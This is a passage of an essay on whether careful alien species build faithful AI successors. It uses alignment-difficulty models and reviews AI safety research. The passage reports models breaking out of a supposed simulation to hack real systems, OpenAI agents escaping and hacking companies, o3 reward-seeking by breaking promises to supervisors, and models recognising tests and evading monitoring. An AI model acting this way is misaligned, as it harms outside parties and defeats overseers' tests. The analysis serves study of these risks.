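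Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that makers don't need to copy their values perfectly, because an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. People could then use its labour to make the next generation of AIs safe. This would make the early steps easier. But a successor has to decide a civilization's future when its makers may no longer be able to correct it, so an AI that follows instructions safely under supervision is not yet a successor.

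Evan Hubinger of Anthropic takes a middle position. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned." He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a median human would want, though he thinks it would be close. He is still very worried about future models.

The most pessimistic view is that no method can control a superintelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that no one has shown the control problem to be solvable and that the evidence suggests it is not. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues gave a mathematical argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Suppose a program could always determine correctly whether any other program would harm people. For any given program, someone could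 write a second one that runs the first to its end and then does something harmful. The second program is harmful only if the first eventually stops, so the program that detects harm could also determine whether the first one stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

The proof is correct but shows less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out an inspector that gives the right answer for every possible program, but a species does not need one. It could build only the kinds of AI it knows how to check and discard any design its inspector could not judge. Control also differs from alignment, since a species might be unable to overrule a successor that still pursues what the species values.

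### What disagreement about difficulty implies

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, applies something like the swamping objection to a single company. He thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, because operational excellence and concern for safety could then be enough. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone." Amodei's view, that the outcome depends on how carefully developers work, holds only if d is moderate and k is fairly high.

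Even someone who doesn't know who is right should expect care to help. Suppose they think d is equally likely to be −5, 0 or 5. There is then a two in three chance that care makes little difference, because alignment is either very easy or very hard. But averaged over the three cases, a careful species has a 63 percent chance of success and a reckless one has a 37 percent chance. The gap is still about 25 percentage points because care makes a large difference when d is 0.

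That average reflects our ignorance, though, and may not describe any actual galaxy. Mathematics and the basic limits of computing are the same everywhere. If they make alignment hard, it is about equally hard for every species, and caution helps either nearly all of them or hardly any.

The difficulty of alignment could also depend on what a species values. *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests that human values may be "narrow," just as people are comfortable only within a small range of temperatures. A future with almost everything we care about could still be terrible if one thing were missing. The post contrasts humans with machines, whose values might be wider, but two biological species could differ in the same way. A species that would be content with many different futures could accept an AI whose values differed slightly from its own.

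The difficulty of alignment could even reverse the effect of care. A species might be careful because it has so many things it could not bear to lose. If careful species had narrow values and faced d = 2, while reckless ones had wide values and faced d = −2, the careful would succeed 12 percent of the time and the reckless 88 percent. There is no evidence on whether care and narrow values go together.

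### Can anyone see a failure in time?

Care helps largely because it lets a species notice problems and respond to them, so k depends on whether a bad AI looks different from a good one before it is too late. In the earlier testing example, tests that caught four out of five bad designs raised a species' chance of success from 60 to 88 percent. If the tests caught only one in twenty, an equally careful species would raise its chance only to 61 percent.

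Soares thinks the usual evidence, an AI behaving well in training, is close to useless because we would expect it whether the AI cares about the right things or about something that merely overlaps with them. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he compared this to watching early humans and trying to decide whether they cared about having descendants or only had drives that happened to produce them. Both theories predict that, for a long time, cleverer humans would have more children. Their predictions differ only once humans invent contraception. When the host pressed him on how much better behaved recent models are than older ones, Soares gave the same answer.

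Good behaviour in training seems to be weak evidence of alignment, but it has some value because tests rule out the many kinds of badly trained AI that misbehave during them. It is still uncertain how many dangerous kinds pass.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged it "very unlikely" that the company's models had severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behaviour generally. It gave four reasons: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. The report rated each reason as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely."

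Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If four checks each had a 30 percent chance of missing a hidden flaw, all four would miss it less than 1 percent of the time if they failed independently, but 30 percent of the time if they all failed for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

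METR examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

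The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions before publication. Their finding is worrying for the carry-over claim because an AI's limited ability does not come from its maker's care. It protects careless makers equally well, and it disappears as AI improves.

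An incident involving Claude Opus 4.6 shows how late a failure can come to light. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. METR warned that the model might have noticed it was being tested, which would weaken the results. METR's confidence rested partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. Nobody involved knew that an early version of the model had broken into a real outside system in January.

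The break-in happened during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the people running the test told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests and reported three similar incidents in July, but missed this one. It found this one in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

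Anthropic judged the behaviour in all four incidents to be misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide this behaviour, yet a failure went unnoticed for seven months at a company that was looking for such failures. But preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to find what its own search had missed, which is how a careful species would hope its institutions work.

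People can also misread a failure after seeing it. Mowshowitz relays a complaint that Anthropic, in a letter it later walked back, told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration." Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

Other developers were slow too. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, recount that AI agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May, reached the internet soon afterwards, and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July.

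These delays were not catastrophic for humans because the AIs involved were not powerful enough to take over. A species has many chances to learn from weak AIs, but perhaps only one with an AI that can prevent its makers from correcting it. Weeks of safe public use are good evidence about a weak AI, but testing a superintelligence this way would mean giving it the opportunity to take control and waiting to see what it did.

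### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

Some causes of failure have little to do with how careful the makers are. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores an AI's work, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The makers hope the AI will learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

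A student who wants to understand history and one who only wants to please the examiner will write the same essay if the examiner rewards understanding, so the two are hard to tell apart. We would have to change what they believe about the examiner and see whose essay changes.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

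One copy of the model was taught that the grader rewarded finishing, and another that it rewarded honesty. With a version from early in training, the first copy broke its promise 40 percent of the time and the second 24 percent. With a late version, the figures were 87 percent and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and the late model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader.

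The researchers put the false information into training documents because a model might recognize an instruction in its prompt as a test. When they tried using prompts, some models did recognize the test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked exactly like loyalty.

Across 14 sets of tasks involving choices of coding style, such as which kind of loop to use, the grader's influence grew over the course of training, while the relative influence of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, stayed flat or changed little. This suggests that longer training doesn't simply make models more responsive to any new information. In a separate test, teaching another OpenAI model to cheat on its tasks raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

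The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results do not show how a released model would behave. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. But ordinary safety training may not remove the problem. If a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it gets the same score as a model that shares its makers' aims, so training does not correct it. Adding more kinds of tasks does not help if the model predicts what the grader will reward on those too.

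This kind of pressure comes from the training method, so a gentle, patient species that trained its AI with rewards could get a reward-seeking successor just as a reckless species could. The study is also a good example of the test Soares asked for, in which the hopeful and grim theories predict different things. The result on these early versions of o3 favoured the grim theory.

A species' character still has some influence. Careful makers would be more likely to run such an experiment (OpenAI took part in this one), to fix a grader that rewards cheating, and to hold back an AI that failed. These habits help only if the makers have a better option once they find the problem.

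### Choosing another method, or waiting

A careful species might refuse to train its AI that way. It could try to design an AI from parts it understands, or rely on narrow tools and never build anything that could take charge. Nobody on Earth has built a general AI by the first method, so it might be impossible or take centuries, though a species without rivals might accept either outcome.

A careful species could also wait for the problem to become easier. The difficulty it faces, d, depends on the methods it has when it builds its AI, whereas the swamping objection treats d as fixed. Suppose d starts at 5 and research lowers it by one every twenty years. A reckless species builds its AI at once and has a 0.0006 percent chance of success. A careful species that builds at once has a 0.03 percent chance. If it waits a century, d falls to 0 and its chance rises to 88 percent, or about 84 percent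 after allowing for a 5 percent risk that something else destroys it in the meantime.

In this example, almost all the benefit comes from being willing to wait rather than from being careful on the day of the launch. This is the best reply to the swamping objection, and it fits what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend for humans. Their claim that present methods would be fatal is a reason to stop using those methods, and it is compatible with thinking that a patient species would do well. AI companies' pauses so far have been far too short to test this.

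The reply holds only if alignment research progresses while the species waits. Some of that research may require more advanced AI, as Amodei argued when he compared early models to bacteria. If so, alignment might get easier for a while and then stop getting easier until someone risks building that AI.

A species also has to know when it is ready. Suppose it waits a century, until it believes d has fallen to 0, but d is actually 3. It then has a 1.8 percent chance of success and has mostly wasted the wait. A careful species would check its estimate more thoroughly, but it would rely on the same kinds of tests that might fail to reveal a bad AI.

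If Yampolskiy is right, d never falls far enough, and a careful species that understood this would build no successor at all.

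## Which species build successors, and which successors spread?

Even if careful species are much better at alignment than reckless ones, they could still produce only a minority of the Galaxy's AI successors, because many careful species might never build one. Reckless species are more likely to build one, and a misaligned AI can outlive its makers and settle other planets.

Suppose 100 careful and 100 reckless species are all able to build a successor. Thirty percent of the careful species build one, and 80 percent of those align it. Ninety percent of the reckless species build one, but only 20 percent of those align it. These invented rates favor careful species more than the earlier rates of 40 and 20 percent did.

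The careful species then produce 30 successors, 24 of them aligned, and the reckless species produce 90, 18 of them aligned. In total, 42 of the 120 successors are aligned, or 35 percent. The table shows how the results change when one or two of the assumptions change. For the case where half the misaligned AIs fail to spread, the table includes only the successors that spread.

| Assumption | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned share |
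|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 42 | 78 | 35% |
| Careful species build as often as reckless ones (90%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Half the misaligned AIs fail to spread | 42 | 39 | 52% |
| Ten careful species for each reckless one | 258 | 132 | 66% |
| Ten to one, and half the misaligned AIs fail to spread | 258 | 66 | 80% |

Abstaining accounts for the whole difference between 50 and 35 percent, since nothing else changes between those two rows. The rise to 52 percent comes from misaligned AIs that destroy themselves, break down or have no interest in leaving home, not from any species' character.

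The 66 percent figure depends on earlier dangers having removed most reckless species before any could build AI. At the hazard rates used above, it takes about five centuries to leave ten careful species for each reckless one. After eighty years, as on Earth, the ratio is only about 1.4 to 1, and the aligned share is just under 40 percent.

The table also assumes that every aligned successor spreads. If half of the careful species' aligned successors stay home, the aligned share of all successors that spread falls from 52 to 43 percent. Most of the aligned successors that spread, 18 out of 30, are then aligned with reckless makers.

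### Declining to build

Whether abstaining lowers the aligned share depends on why species abstain. Suppose the 70 careful species that abstained did so because their designs kept failing tests, and only 20 percent of them would have succeeded. If they had built successors anyway, they would have added 14 aligned AIs and 56 misaligned ones to the Galaxy. There would then be 190 successors, 56 of them aligned, and the aligned share would be 29 percent instead of 35.

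Now suppose they held back out of a general dislike of the idea, and 80 percent of them would have built aligned successors. If they had built, 98 of the 190 successors would be aligned, or 52 percent. In this example, abstaining lowers the aligned share only if the abstainers would have succeeded more than 35 percent of the time. A species that refuses after failing its own tests is probably below that threshold, but one that refuses on principle could be well above it.

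Care alone is also not enough to make a species abstain for good, as the Velm found. If a species lives in a thousand independent towns, and each has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the ban in a given century, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. The town that does is likely to be among the least careful.

Some successors of careful species would therefore come from their most reckless members. If half of the 30 successors in the example had reckless makers who aligned them only 20 percent of the time, the aligned share of all successors would fall from 35 to 27.5 percent. A careful species without strong institutions may contribute to the total much as a reckless one would.

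A species loses far less by building a successor late than by never building one. A civilization that spreads at 1 percent of the speed of light covers three light-years in three centuries, which is less than the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. Technological species probably arise millions of years apart, so waiting a few centuries would seldom decide which of them settles a region first. A short delay matters much more between rivals on the same planet, where the first AI might take control of everything within a few years.

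Species that never build a successor also complicate Dick's argument that old civilizations are probably machines. In the example, 80 of the 200 species remain biological, and 70 of those are careful. But to become ancient, they would have to make themselves far safer than the careful species in the earlier examples, without a successor's help.

### Values that favour expansion

If a careful species builds an aligned successor, that successor may have values that make it slow to settle other stars, and other successors may take most of the space first.

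Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, argues that we should expect this kind of selection. "Grabby" civilizations keep expanding and taking resources. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilizations with the most territory will tend to have values that strongly encourage expansion. For example, an AI that wants to spread for its own sake will probably settle more planets than one that dislikes polluting space.

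Buhler distinguishes selection between civilizations from selection within one. Selection within a civilization could matter even if its successor starts out fully aligned. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in 1998 that colonists far from home, with no property rights in unsettled territory, should come to "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge." To stay aligned as it spreads, a successor would have to prevent this change in its colonies. This is another alignment problem, and it would recur with every colony that can found others.

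If a civilization fixes its values early and permanently, selection can act only between civilizations. Buhler thinks this leaves much less room for selection, but a difference in speed could still have a large effect. Suppose aligned successors spread half as fast as misaligned ones because they check each colony before founding the next. In the same time, and before meeting anyone else, each misaligned successor settles a sphere with twice the radius and eight times the volume. The 42 aligned successors that spread would then hold 12 percent of the settled space, and the 39 misaligned ones 88 percent. Once the spheres grow wider than the Galaxy's thin disc, the volume ratio falls towards four to one, and the aligned share rises towards 21 percent.

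Buhler gives a good reason to doubt that speeds would differ this much. A civilization can usually get more of whatever it wants by taking territory first and deciding how to use it later. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who want as many people as possible to lead rich, happy lives would expand nearly as eagerly as agents who want only to expand. Buhler finds this argument thought-provoking but not conclusive.

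The argument works less well for caution than for happiness. A successor can postpone making people happy until it has claimed the planets, but it cannot postpone being careful about founding colonies until after it has founded them. A faithful successor would value caution for its own sake if its makers did. If they were cautious only because they had a lot to lose, it might hurry when hurrying was safer.

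Several readers thought the selection would be weak. One guessed that it is "extremely weak" between civilizations and fairly weak within them, observing that the people competing to control advanced AI on Earth seem grabbier than average, but not drastically so. Another pointed out that if ships can travel at nearly the speed of light, slightly grabby civilizations would spread about as fast as extremely grabby ones.

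A further comment described how scruples could matter even if every civilization wanted to expand. If the only way to reach the most advanced technology is to create computer programs that suffer, civilizations that refuse will lose to those that don't mind. If there are many ways to reach it, a civilization can refuse that one and take another. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth.

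In another comment, Will Aldred expects biological evolution, culture and the danger of self-destruction to shape the values of surviving species, and space settlement to then favour grabby ones. But some of those species lose control of their AI. Misaligned AIs' values are probably spread more evenly over everything a mind could want, so misalignment undoes some of the earlier selection. How much depends on how often alignment fails and how close the misaligned AIs' values are to their creators'.

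This seems right about selection for peacefulness, which an AI with unrelated goals would not inherit. But misalignment may not undo selection for grabbiness, because more territory would help with most of such an AI's possible goals. Misaligned AIs could therefore lose their makers' restraint and still have reason to expand.

Aldred also asked how many civilizations would know enough not to build superintelligence if alignment were effectively impossible. If every careful species knew this, none would build a successor, so the AIs that spread would all come from reckless species and be misaligned.

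### Filters and races

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) begins a series of posts on whether other civilizations would do as much good with the resources of space as humanity would. Riché starts by assuming that they would, unless we learn something that sets humanity apart.

A reader asked whether leaving the stars to aliens was then much the same as letting a misaligned AI loose. Riché replied that it was not, because alien civilizations also have a chance of aligning their AI with good moral values, while an AI already known to be misaligned does not belong in the same comparison. (Good values are a stronger requirement than faithfulness to the makers.)

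To compare humans and aliens fairly, we should look at both at the same stage. In the example of 200 species, 42 produce an aligned successor, so a species chosen at random has a 21 percent chance of doing so. A successor chosen at random has a 35 percent chance of being aligned. For a successor that spreads, the chance is 52 percent if half the misaligned ones fail to spread. If humanity leaves some stars unsettled, the successors that claim them will be ones that spread, so 52 percent is the relevant figure for aliens. We should compare it with the chance that a human successor is aligned, assuming that it also spreads.

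Later posts in the series consider what might eliminate civilizations before they settle space. War could wipe out species that cooperate poorly, fight often or have little empathy for victims of war, and a damaged climate could wipe out those that can't coordinate. These filters resemble Sagan's. Riché's introduction to the series quotes the writer Brian Tomasik's warning that a species might suppress infighting through authoritarian rule or through loyalty limited to members' own group. Such a species could pass the filter without much kindness or caution.

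One of the proposed filters even works against peaceful species. A society that has no conflicts for a very long time may face little pressure to keep its culture suited to survival. Its habits could drift until it loses important abilities or becomes more likely to die out. This idea is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that the species with the longest peace will be the most capable.

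According to the series, all these filters probably matter much less than a succession of races in which the winner takes nearly everything. Kinds of life compete first, then planets, species, regions, countries and companies, and finally individuals trying to influence the first superintelligent AIs. Most of these races favor those who start early or move fast. On Earth, the winners might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top ten thousand if power is more widely spread.

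If that is right, the average character of a species matters less than the character of the few members who build its successor. The races would tend to put fast-moving people in charge, even in a mostly careful species. But the series does not estimate the strength of the races or the filters, so its ranking of the two is a judgement. A species that had kept dangerous weapons under control for centuries might also be able to stop its final race, or at least choose who takes part.

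The series assumes that surviving species will create a space-faring civilization as soon as they can, which leaves out careful species that choose not to. This omission has little effect on estimates of who holds the stars, because those species hold almost none, but it does affect estimates of how often careful species have successors at all.

Riché also leaves open how a civilization's traits affect its ability to align AI. If careful species in the example aligned their AI only 20 percent of the time, as reckless ones do, then 20 percent of all successors would be aligned, no matter how many reckless species earlier dangers had removed.

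### When the AI dies too

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that AI usually destroys civilizations before they settle a second planet. He argues that software improves much faster than spacecraft. A species already living on several planets could lose one to a disaster and learn from it, or test its AI somewhere isolated, but most species would probably have powerful AI long before they had a second self-sufficient home.

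On this view, civilizations that send radio signals typically last 100 to 200 years. With optimistic figures for the other terms of the Drake equation, the number of them in the Galaxy at any time is about one hundredth of their average lifetime in years, which gives one or two. That would be consistent with the failure to find any.

Garrett describes two ways for AI to end a civilization. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups could use it as a weapon and set off a nuclear war that destroys both the species and its machines. Or a superintelligence could kill its makers, for instance with an engineered virus. Only the war clearly explains why we see no other civilizations, because a superintelligence that killed its makers would outlive them. Garrett says that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy.

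For the filter to work, many AIs would therefore have to perish with their makers or soon afterwards. This is possible because destroying a civilization takes less ability than replacing it. An AI that killed everyone might not yet be able to run the power stations and chip factories it needed. It might also care little about its own survival, perhaps because its makers had trained it that way.

In the example, if three quarters of the misaligned AIs fail to spread, the aligned share of the AIs that do spread rises to 68 percent. If all the misaligned AIs fail, it rises to 100 percent. A filter that destroys misaligned AIs would leave fewer successors, but they would be more faithful on average.

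A war fought with early AI would have a similar effect. Suppose such wars destroy half of the reckless species before they build a successor, but none of the careful ones. Reckless species then produce only 45 successors, 9 of them aligned, and the aligned share of all successors rises from 35 to 44 percent. So AI could itself be one of the dangers that eliminate more reckless species than careful ones, as long as its early disasters leave nothing behind that can spread.

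### Backups among the stars

A successor that survives might not spread. The astrophysicist Sergei Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations will hand more of their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in expanding for prestige or romance. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed in 2009 that civilizations that expand too quickly tend to collapse, so the ones that last may expand slowly or not at all. Either idea could apply especially to a careful species, whose successor would be reluctant to take risks for prestige.

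*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* replies that a cautious civilization has a good reason to expand, because one planetary system is a single point of failure. Without building an empire, it could protect itself by sending small, uncrewed machines to other stars with copies of its knowledge, its machine designs and the genetic information of its living things.

Spreading to other stars could take very few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. About 10,000 star systems lie within 100 light-years. A civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each in 10,000 years. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, their descendants could number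 between a million and a billion within a few million years.

The paper expresses the choice as an inequality. Let V be the value a civilization places on its survival and on preserving what it knows, p the chance that a local disaster would destroy both, and c the cost of the backups, measured in the same terms as V. Sending backups is worthwhile if

pV > c

Since c is tiny, almost any civilization that cares about its future should send some. But the inequality leaves out the possibility that the backups themselves go wrong. If q is the chance that a colony turns into a threat that costs the civilization everything it values, the condition becomes

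pV > c + qV

With c close to zero, backups are worthwhile only if they prevent more risk than they create (p > q). Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-copying probes could spread like an infection, and suggested that advanced civilizations might avoid them for that reason. To reduce this risk, the paper proposes limiting how often probes copy themselves, inspecting them locally and building in ways to shut them down. Those precautions would lower q, but a civilization would have to trust them across light-years and might learn of a problem a century too late.

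A careful species' successor could reasonably choose to expand or not. If it expanded, it would probably do so slowly and with few copies, so the earlier calculation about speed becomes relevant. A misaligned AI would also want to protect its goals, but if it worried less about rogue colonies, it would have fewer reasons to slow down.

At 1 percent of the speed of light, a probe can cross the Galaxy's disc in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Even if 99 out of 100 old successors were unpersuaded by the inequality and stayed at home, the remaining one could have reached our region long ago. The paper concludes that civilizations capable of this kind of expansion probably never arose close enough to reach the Solar System. That would apply to both aligned and misaligned successors, so their relative numbers may describe distant parts of the Galaxy, or the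 future, better than our own neighbourhood.

### The ones we could detect

Astronomers tend to find whatever is easiest to see. Fewer than one star in a hundred is a giant, but giants make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye because they are bright enough to see from far away. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) likewise expects the first alien civilization we detect to be atypical. It will probably be very "loud," meaning that it gives off far more energy than most, and it may be unstable or dying.

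A telescope can detect a source at a distance proportional to the square root of its power, so the volume in which the source is detectable grows as the power raised to 3/2. Let η be the fraction of all civilizations' time that they spend in a loud phase, and let L₊ and L₋ be the power they give off when loud and when quiet. If η is small, then

(loud civilizations detected) / (quiet civilizations detected) ≈ η × (L₊/L₋)^(3/2)

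Even if civilizations are loud for only a millionth of their history, loud ones make up most detections once they are more than 10,000 times as powerful as quiet ones. In a history of 10,000 years, the loud phase would last about four days. To be bright enough, a typical civilization would have to release about 1 percent of its lifetime's energy in those four days.

Kipping notes that the brightest thing humanity could do at present is fight a global nuclear war. The first civilization we detect might therefore be one that is failing its technological adolescence, whereas Sagan expected a message to come from one that had survived it. But a civilization can also be loud on purpose, for example by building a powerful radio beacon. At a SETI meeting in 1971, James Elliot suggested setting off the world's nuclear weapons as a signal to aliens. Kipping's argument requires only that loud civilizations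 be rare and bright, not that they be unstable.

The same effect could change the share of aligned successors among those we detect. Suppose misaligned AIs that spread are four times as bright as aligned ones, because they use every resource they can reach. We could then detect each one in eight times the volume of space, and the aligned share would fall from 52 percent of those that spread to 12 percent of those detected. If aligned successors were four times as bright instead, perhaps because their makers wanted contact with others, the aligned share would rise from 52 percent to 90 percent.

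How long a civilization stays visible also matters, which favours slow developers. In Garrett (2025), *Blink and you'll miss it*, a civilization becomes visible when its technology is powerful enough to notice from another star, and disappears when it moves on to technology we can't recognize. Garrett assumes that its technology improves a millionfold in between, which takes about twenty doublings. The civilization is therefore visible for about 2,000 years if each doubling takes 100 years, 500 years if each takes 25, and 100 years if each takes five.

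Slow developers should therefore make up a larger share of the civilizations that searches find than of all civilizations. Garrett mentions deliberate decisions to limit technology as one possible reason for slow development, and careful species seem especially likely to make such decisions. Suppose the 80 species in the example that never build a successor are visible for 2,000 years each, and the 120 successors for 100 years each. If civilizations of both kinds appear at a steady rate and their signals are equally bright, 93 percent of those visible at any moment are biological species with no successor, and seven out of eight of these are careful.

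Those species would have to survive for the full 2,000 years, and many would not. Greater brightness could also offset a shorter period of visibility. By Kipping's rule, we would detect a successor visible for a twentieth as long equally often if it were only about 7.4 times as bright. If we detected a civilization and knew nothing else about it, we could not tell whether it was more likely to be a patient species or a short-lived, wasteful machine.

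Both kinds of search could miss successors that expand quietly, even if they are common. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* recommends looking for small artefacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, where they could survive for a very long time. An inactive probe on the Moon would be strong evidence that somebody's machines had spread, but it might not show whether they were still doing what their makers wanted.

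## Would a peaceful species' faithful successor be peaceful?

If we learned that a probe on the Moon was doing exactly what its makers wanted, and that they had not fought a war in ten thousand years, we would still know little about how it would treat humans. An aligned AI would preserve its makers' hostility as reliably as their kindness, so the probe's conduct would depend on why they stopped fighting and whether they were ever peaceful toward anyone else.

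The science writer Keith Cooper doubts that survivors must be kind. In *SETI and Altruism* (Centauri Dreams, 2020), he points out that a species could be at peace with itself but malevolent towards life on other planets, or could owe its peace to a dictatorship. He also doubts that the usual biological reasons for altruism apply between stars. Animals help their kin because they share genes, but aliens don't share ours. Animals also help others who may return the favour, but a returned favour could take centuries to arrive from another star.

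Cooper mainly disputes the expectation that aliens will spend heavily on radio beacons for our benefit. Peace requires much less goodwill than that, since a successor that cared nothing for us would still leave us alone if it had no reason to come here.

In *Aliens*, Peter Turchin, who studies how human societies evolve, accepts that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years. He thinks this happened mainly because cooperating groups grew larger and suppressed fighting among their members. But wars between groups also grew. For example, if raids kill 100 people a year among 10,000 villagers, each villager has a 1 percent annual risk. If a war between two states kills 10,000 people a year out of 10 million, the risk is 0.1 percent, although a hundred times as many people die. So the members of a species can become much safer from each other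 while the species gets better at attacking outsiders.

Turchin adds that wars between culturally dissimilar peoples have been much more likely to lead to atrocities. Most people are reluctant to kill other humans and overcome this by persuading themselves that the enemy is not really human, which they would not need to do with aliens.

### What a successor would inherit

A species can be at peace because its members care about each other, because they fear retaliation, or because a central power stops them from fighting. These kinds of peace can look the same from outside, but a faithful successor would inherit something different in each case.

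Concern for others is the most durable reason for peace because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to retaliate. If the makers cared about each other before they had bombs, their successor will still care about them when bombs no longer matter. But the successor also inherits the limits of that concern. In his 2022 essay, Soares suggested that humans came to care about strangers through an unusual mixture of conditions. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, they couldn't work out whether each kind act would benefit them, and natural selection didn't have time to narrow their sympathies again. A species whose members only ever depended on their sisters might be devoted to them and feel nothing for anyone else.

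A species might instead be peaceful because it fears retaliation. Two continents, for example, might keep the peace for a thousand years because each could destroy the other. If they built a successor aligned with both, it would keep the peace between them because both want to be safe. But they showed restraint only to stay alive, and that reason wouldn't apply if the successor found a planet whose inhabitants had no weapons.

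However, a thousand years of forced peace might change what the makers value. Children who grew up under the truce might find war disgusting, regardless of the balance of weapons. Their successor would then inherit that disgust. An outsider could not tell from the peace alone whether this had happened.

A peaceful species might also turn warlike when it feels threatened. Fog (2017), in *Warlike and Peaceful Societies*, argues that humans evolved to become authoritarian and belligerent under collective danger and tolerant when secure. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years*, a study of the central Andes, is consistent with this. Regions there alternated between peace and violence, and a stable climate predicted peace better than a good average climate did.

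If other species are like this, a faithful successor might inherit the whole pattern, including responses to collective danger that nobody has seen for ten thousand years. Meeting an unknown civilization could easily count as such a danger. But a successor with the energy of many stars might feel secure nearly all the time.

Enforcement can keep the peace without changing what anyone wants, and a little of it may be enough. *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems* reports that in one group of macaque monkeys, other members policed only 17 of 1,100 observed conflicts effectively. An experiment that disabled the policing showed that this was enough to lower aggression throughout the group.

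A species kept at peace by a world government may have survived because it had no rival powers to deal with. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, which estimates nuclear risk from Earth's Cold War, notes that a unified planet might never develop nuclear deterrence. Such a species would have little experience of living beside an equal it could not command. A successor aligned with the government may regard strangers as people who have not yet submitted to its law, while one aligned with the citizens may inherit quarrels that only the police had kept in check.

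### Do peaceful societies last longer?

The psychologist Albert Harrison argued in several works from the mid-1990s on that most advanced civilizations are peaceful. Harrison and Dick summarize his evidence in an essay on the long-term effects of contact. Autocracies, which settle problems by force, have been giving way to democracies, which prefer to negotiate. Wars have become less frequent and less intense. In mathematical models, nations that avoid aggression and join defensive pacts outlast those that attack others.

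The essay warns that the trends might be random variation that looks important only because of when we live, and that even a real law of human behaviour might not hold for aliens. Both warnings seem right, and the evidence has other weaknesses.

The first two trends mostly concern peace among people in the same system. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, which compares societies known to anthropologists, found that those with more participatory politics had less war within the society or language group. This finding does not show how they treated foreigners. The study also found that war in general was associated with unpredictable resource shortages and, less strongly, with raising children to mistrust others.

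The decline in war may also have causes that would not apply between stars. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) models countries that choose their allies and can attack each other. In the model, no network of alliances is both peaceful and stable without trade. Trade gives countries more allies, which makes them harder to attack, and less reason to attack the allies they have. Jackson and Nei consider the sharp drop in wars between states since 1950 consistent with this. If they are right, much of the peace is due to trade and need not mean that humans have become gentler.

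Harrison's third kind of evidence bears most directly on the question because it concerns which societies last, but it relies on conditions that a powerful successor could escape. In the usual models of cooperation, two parties meet repeatedly. Suppose each earns 3 points a round by cooperating, and one can earn 5 in a single round by cheating. The other then stops trusting it, and both earn 1 in every later round. Cheating earns more in total unless the chance of another round is at least one half. A conqueror that destroys its victim in the first round reduces that chance to zero.

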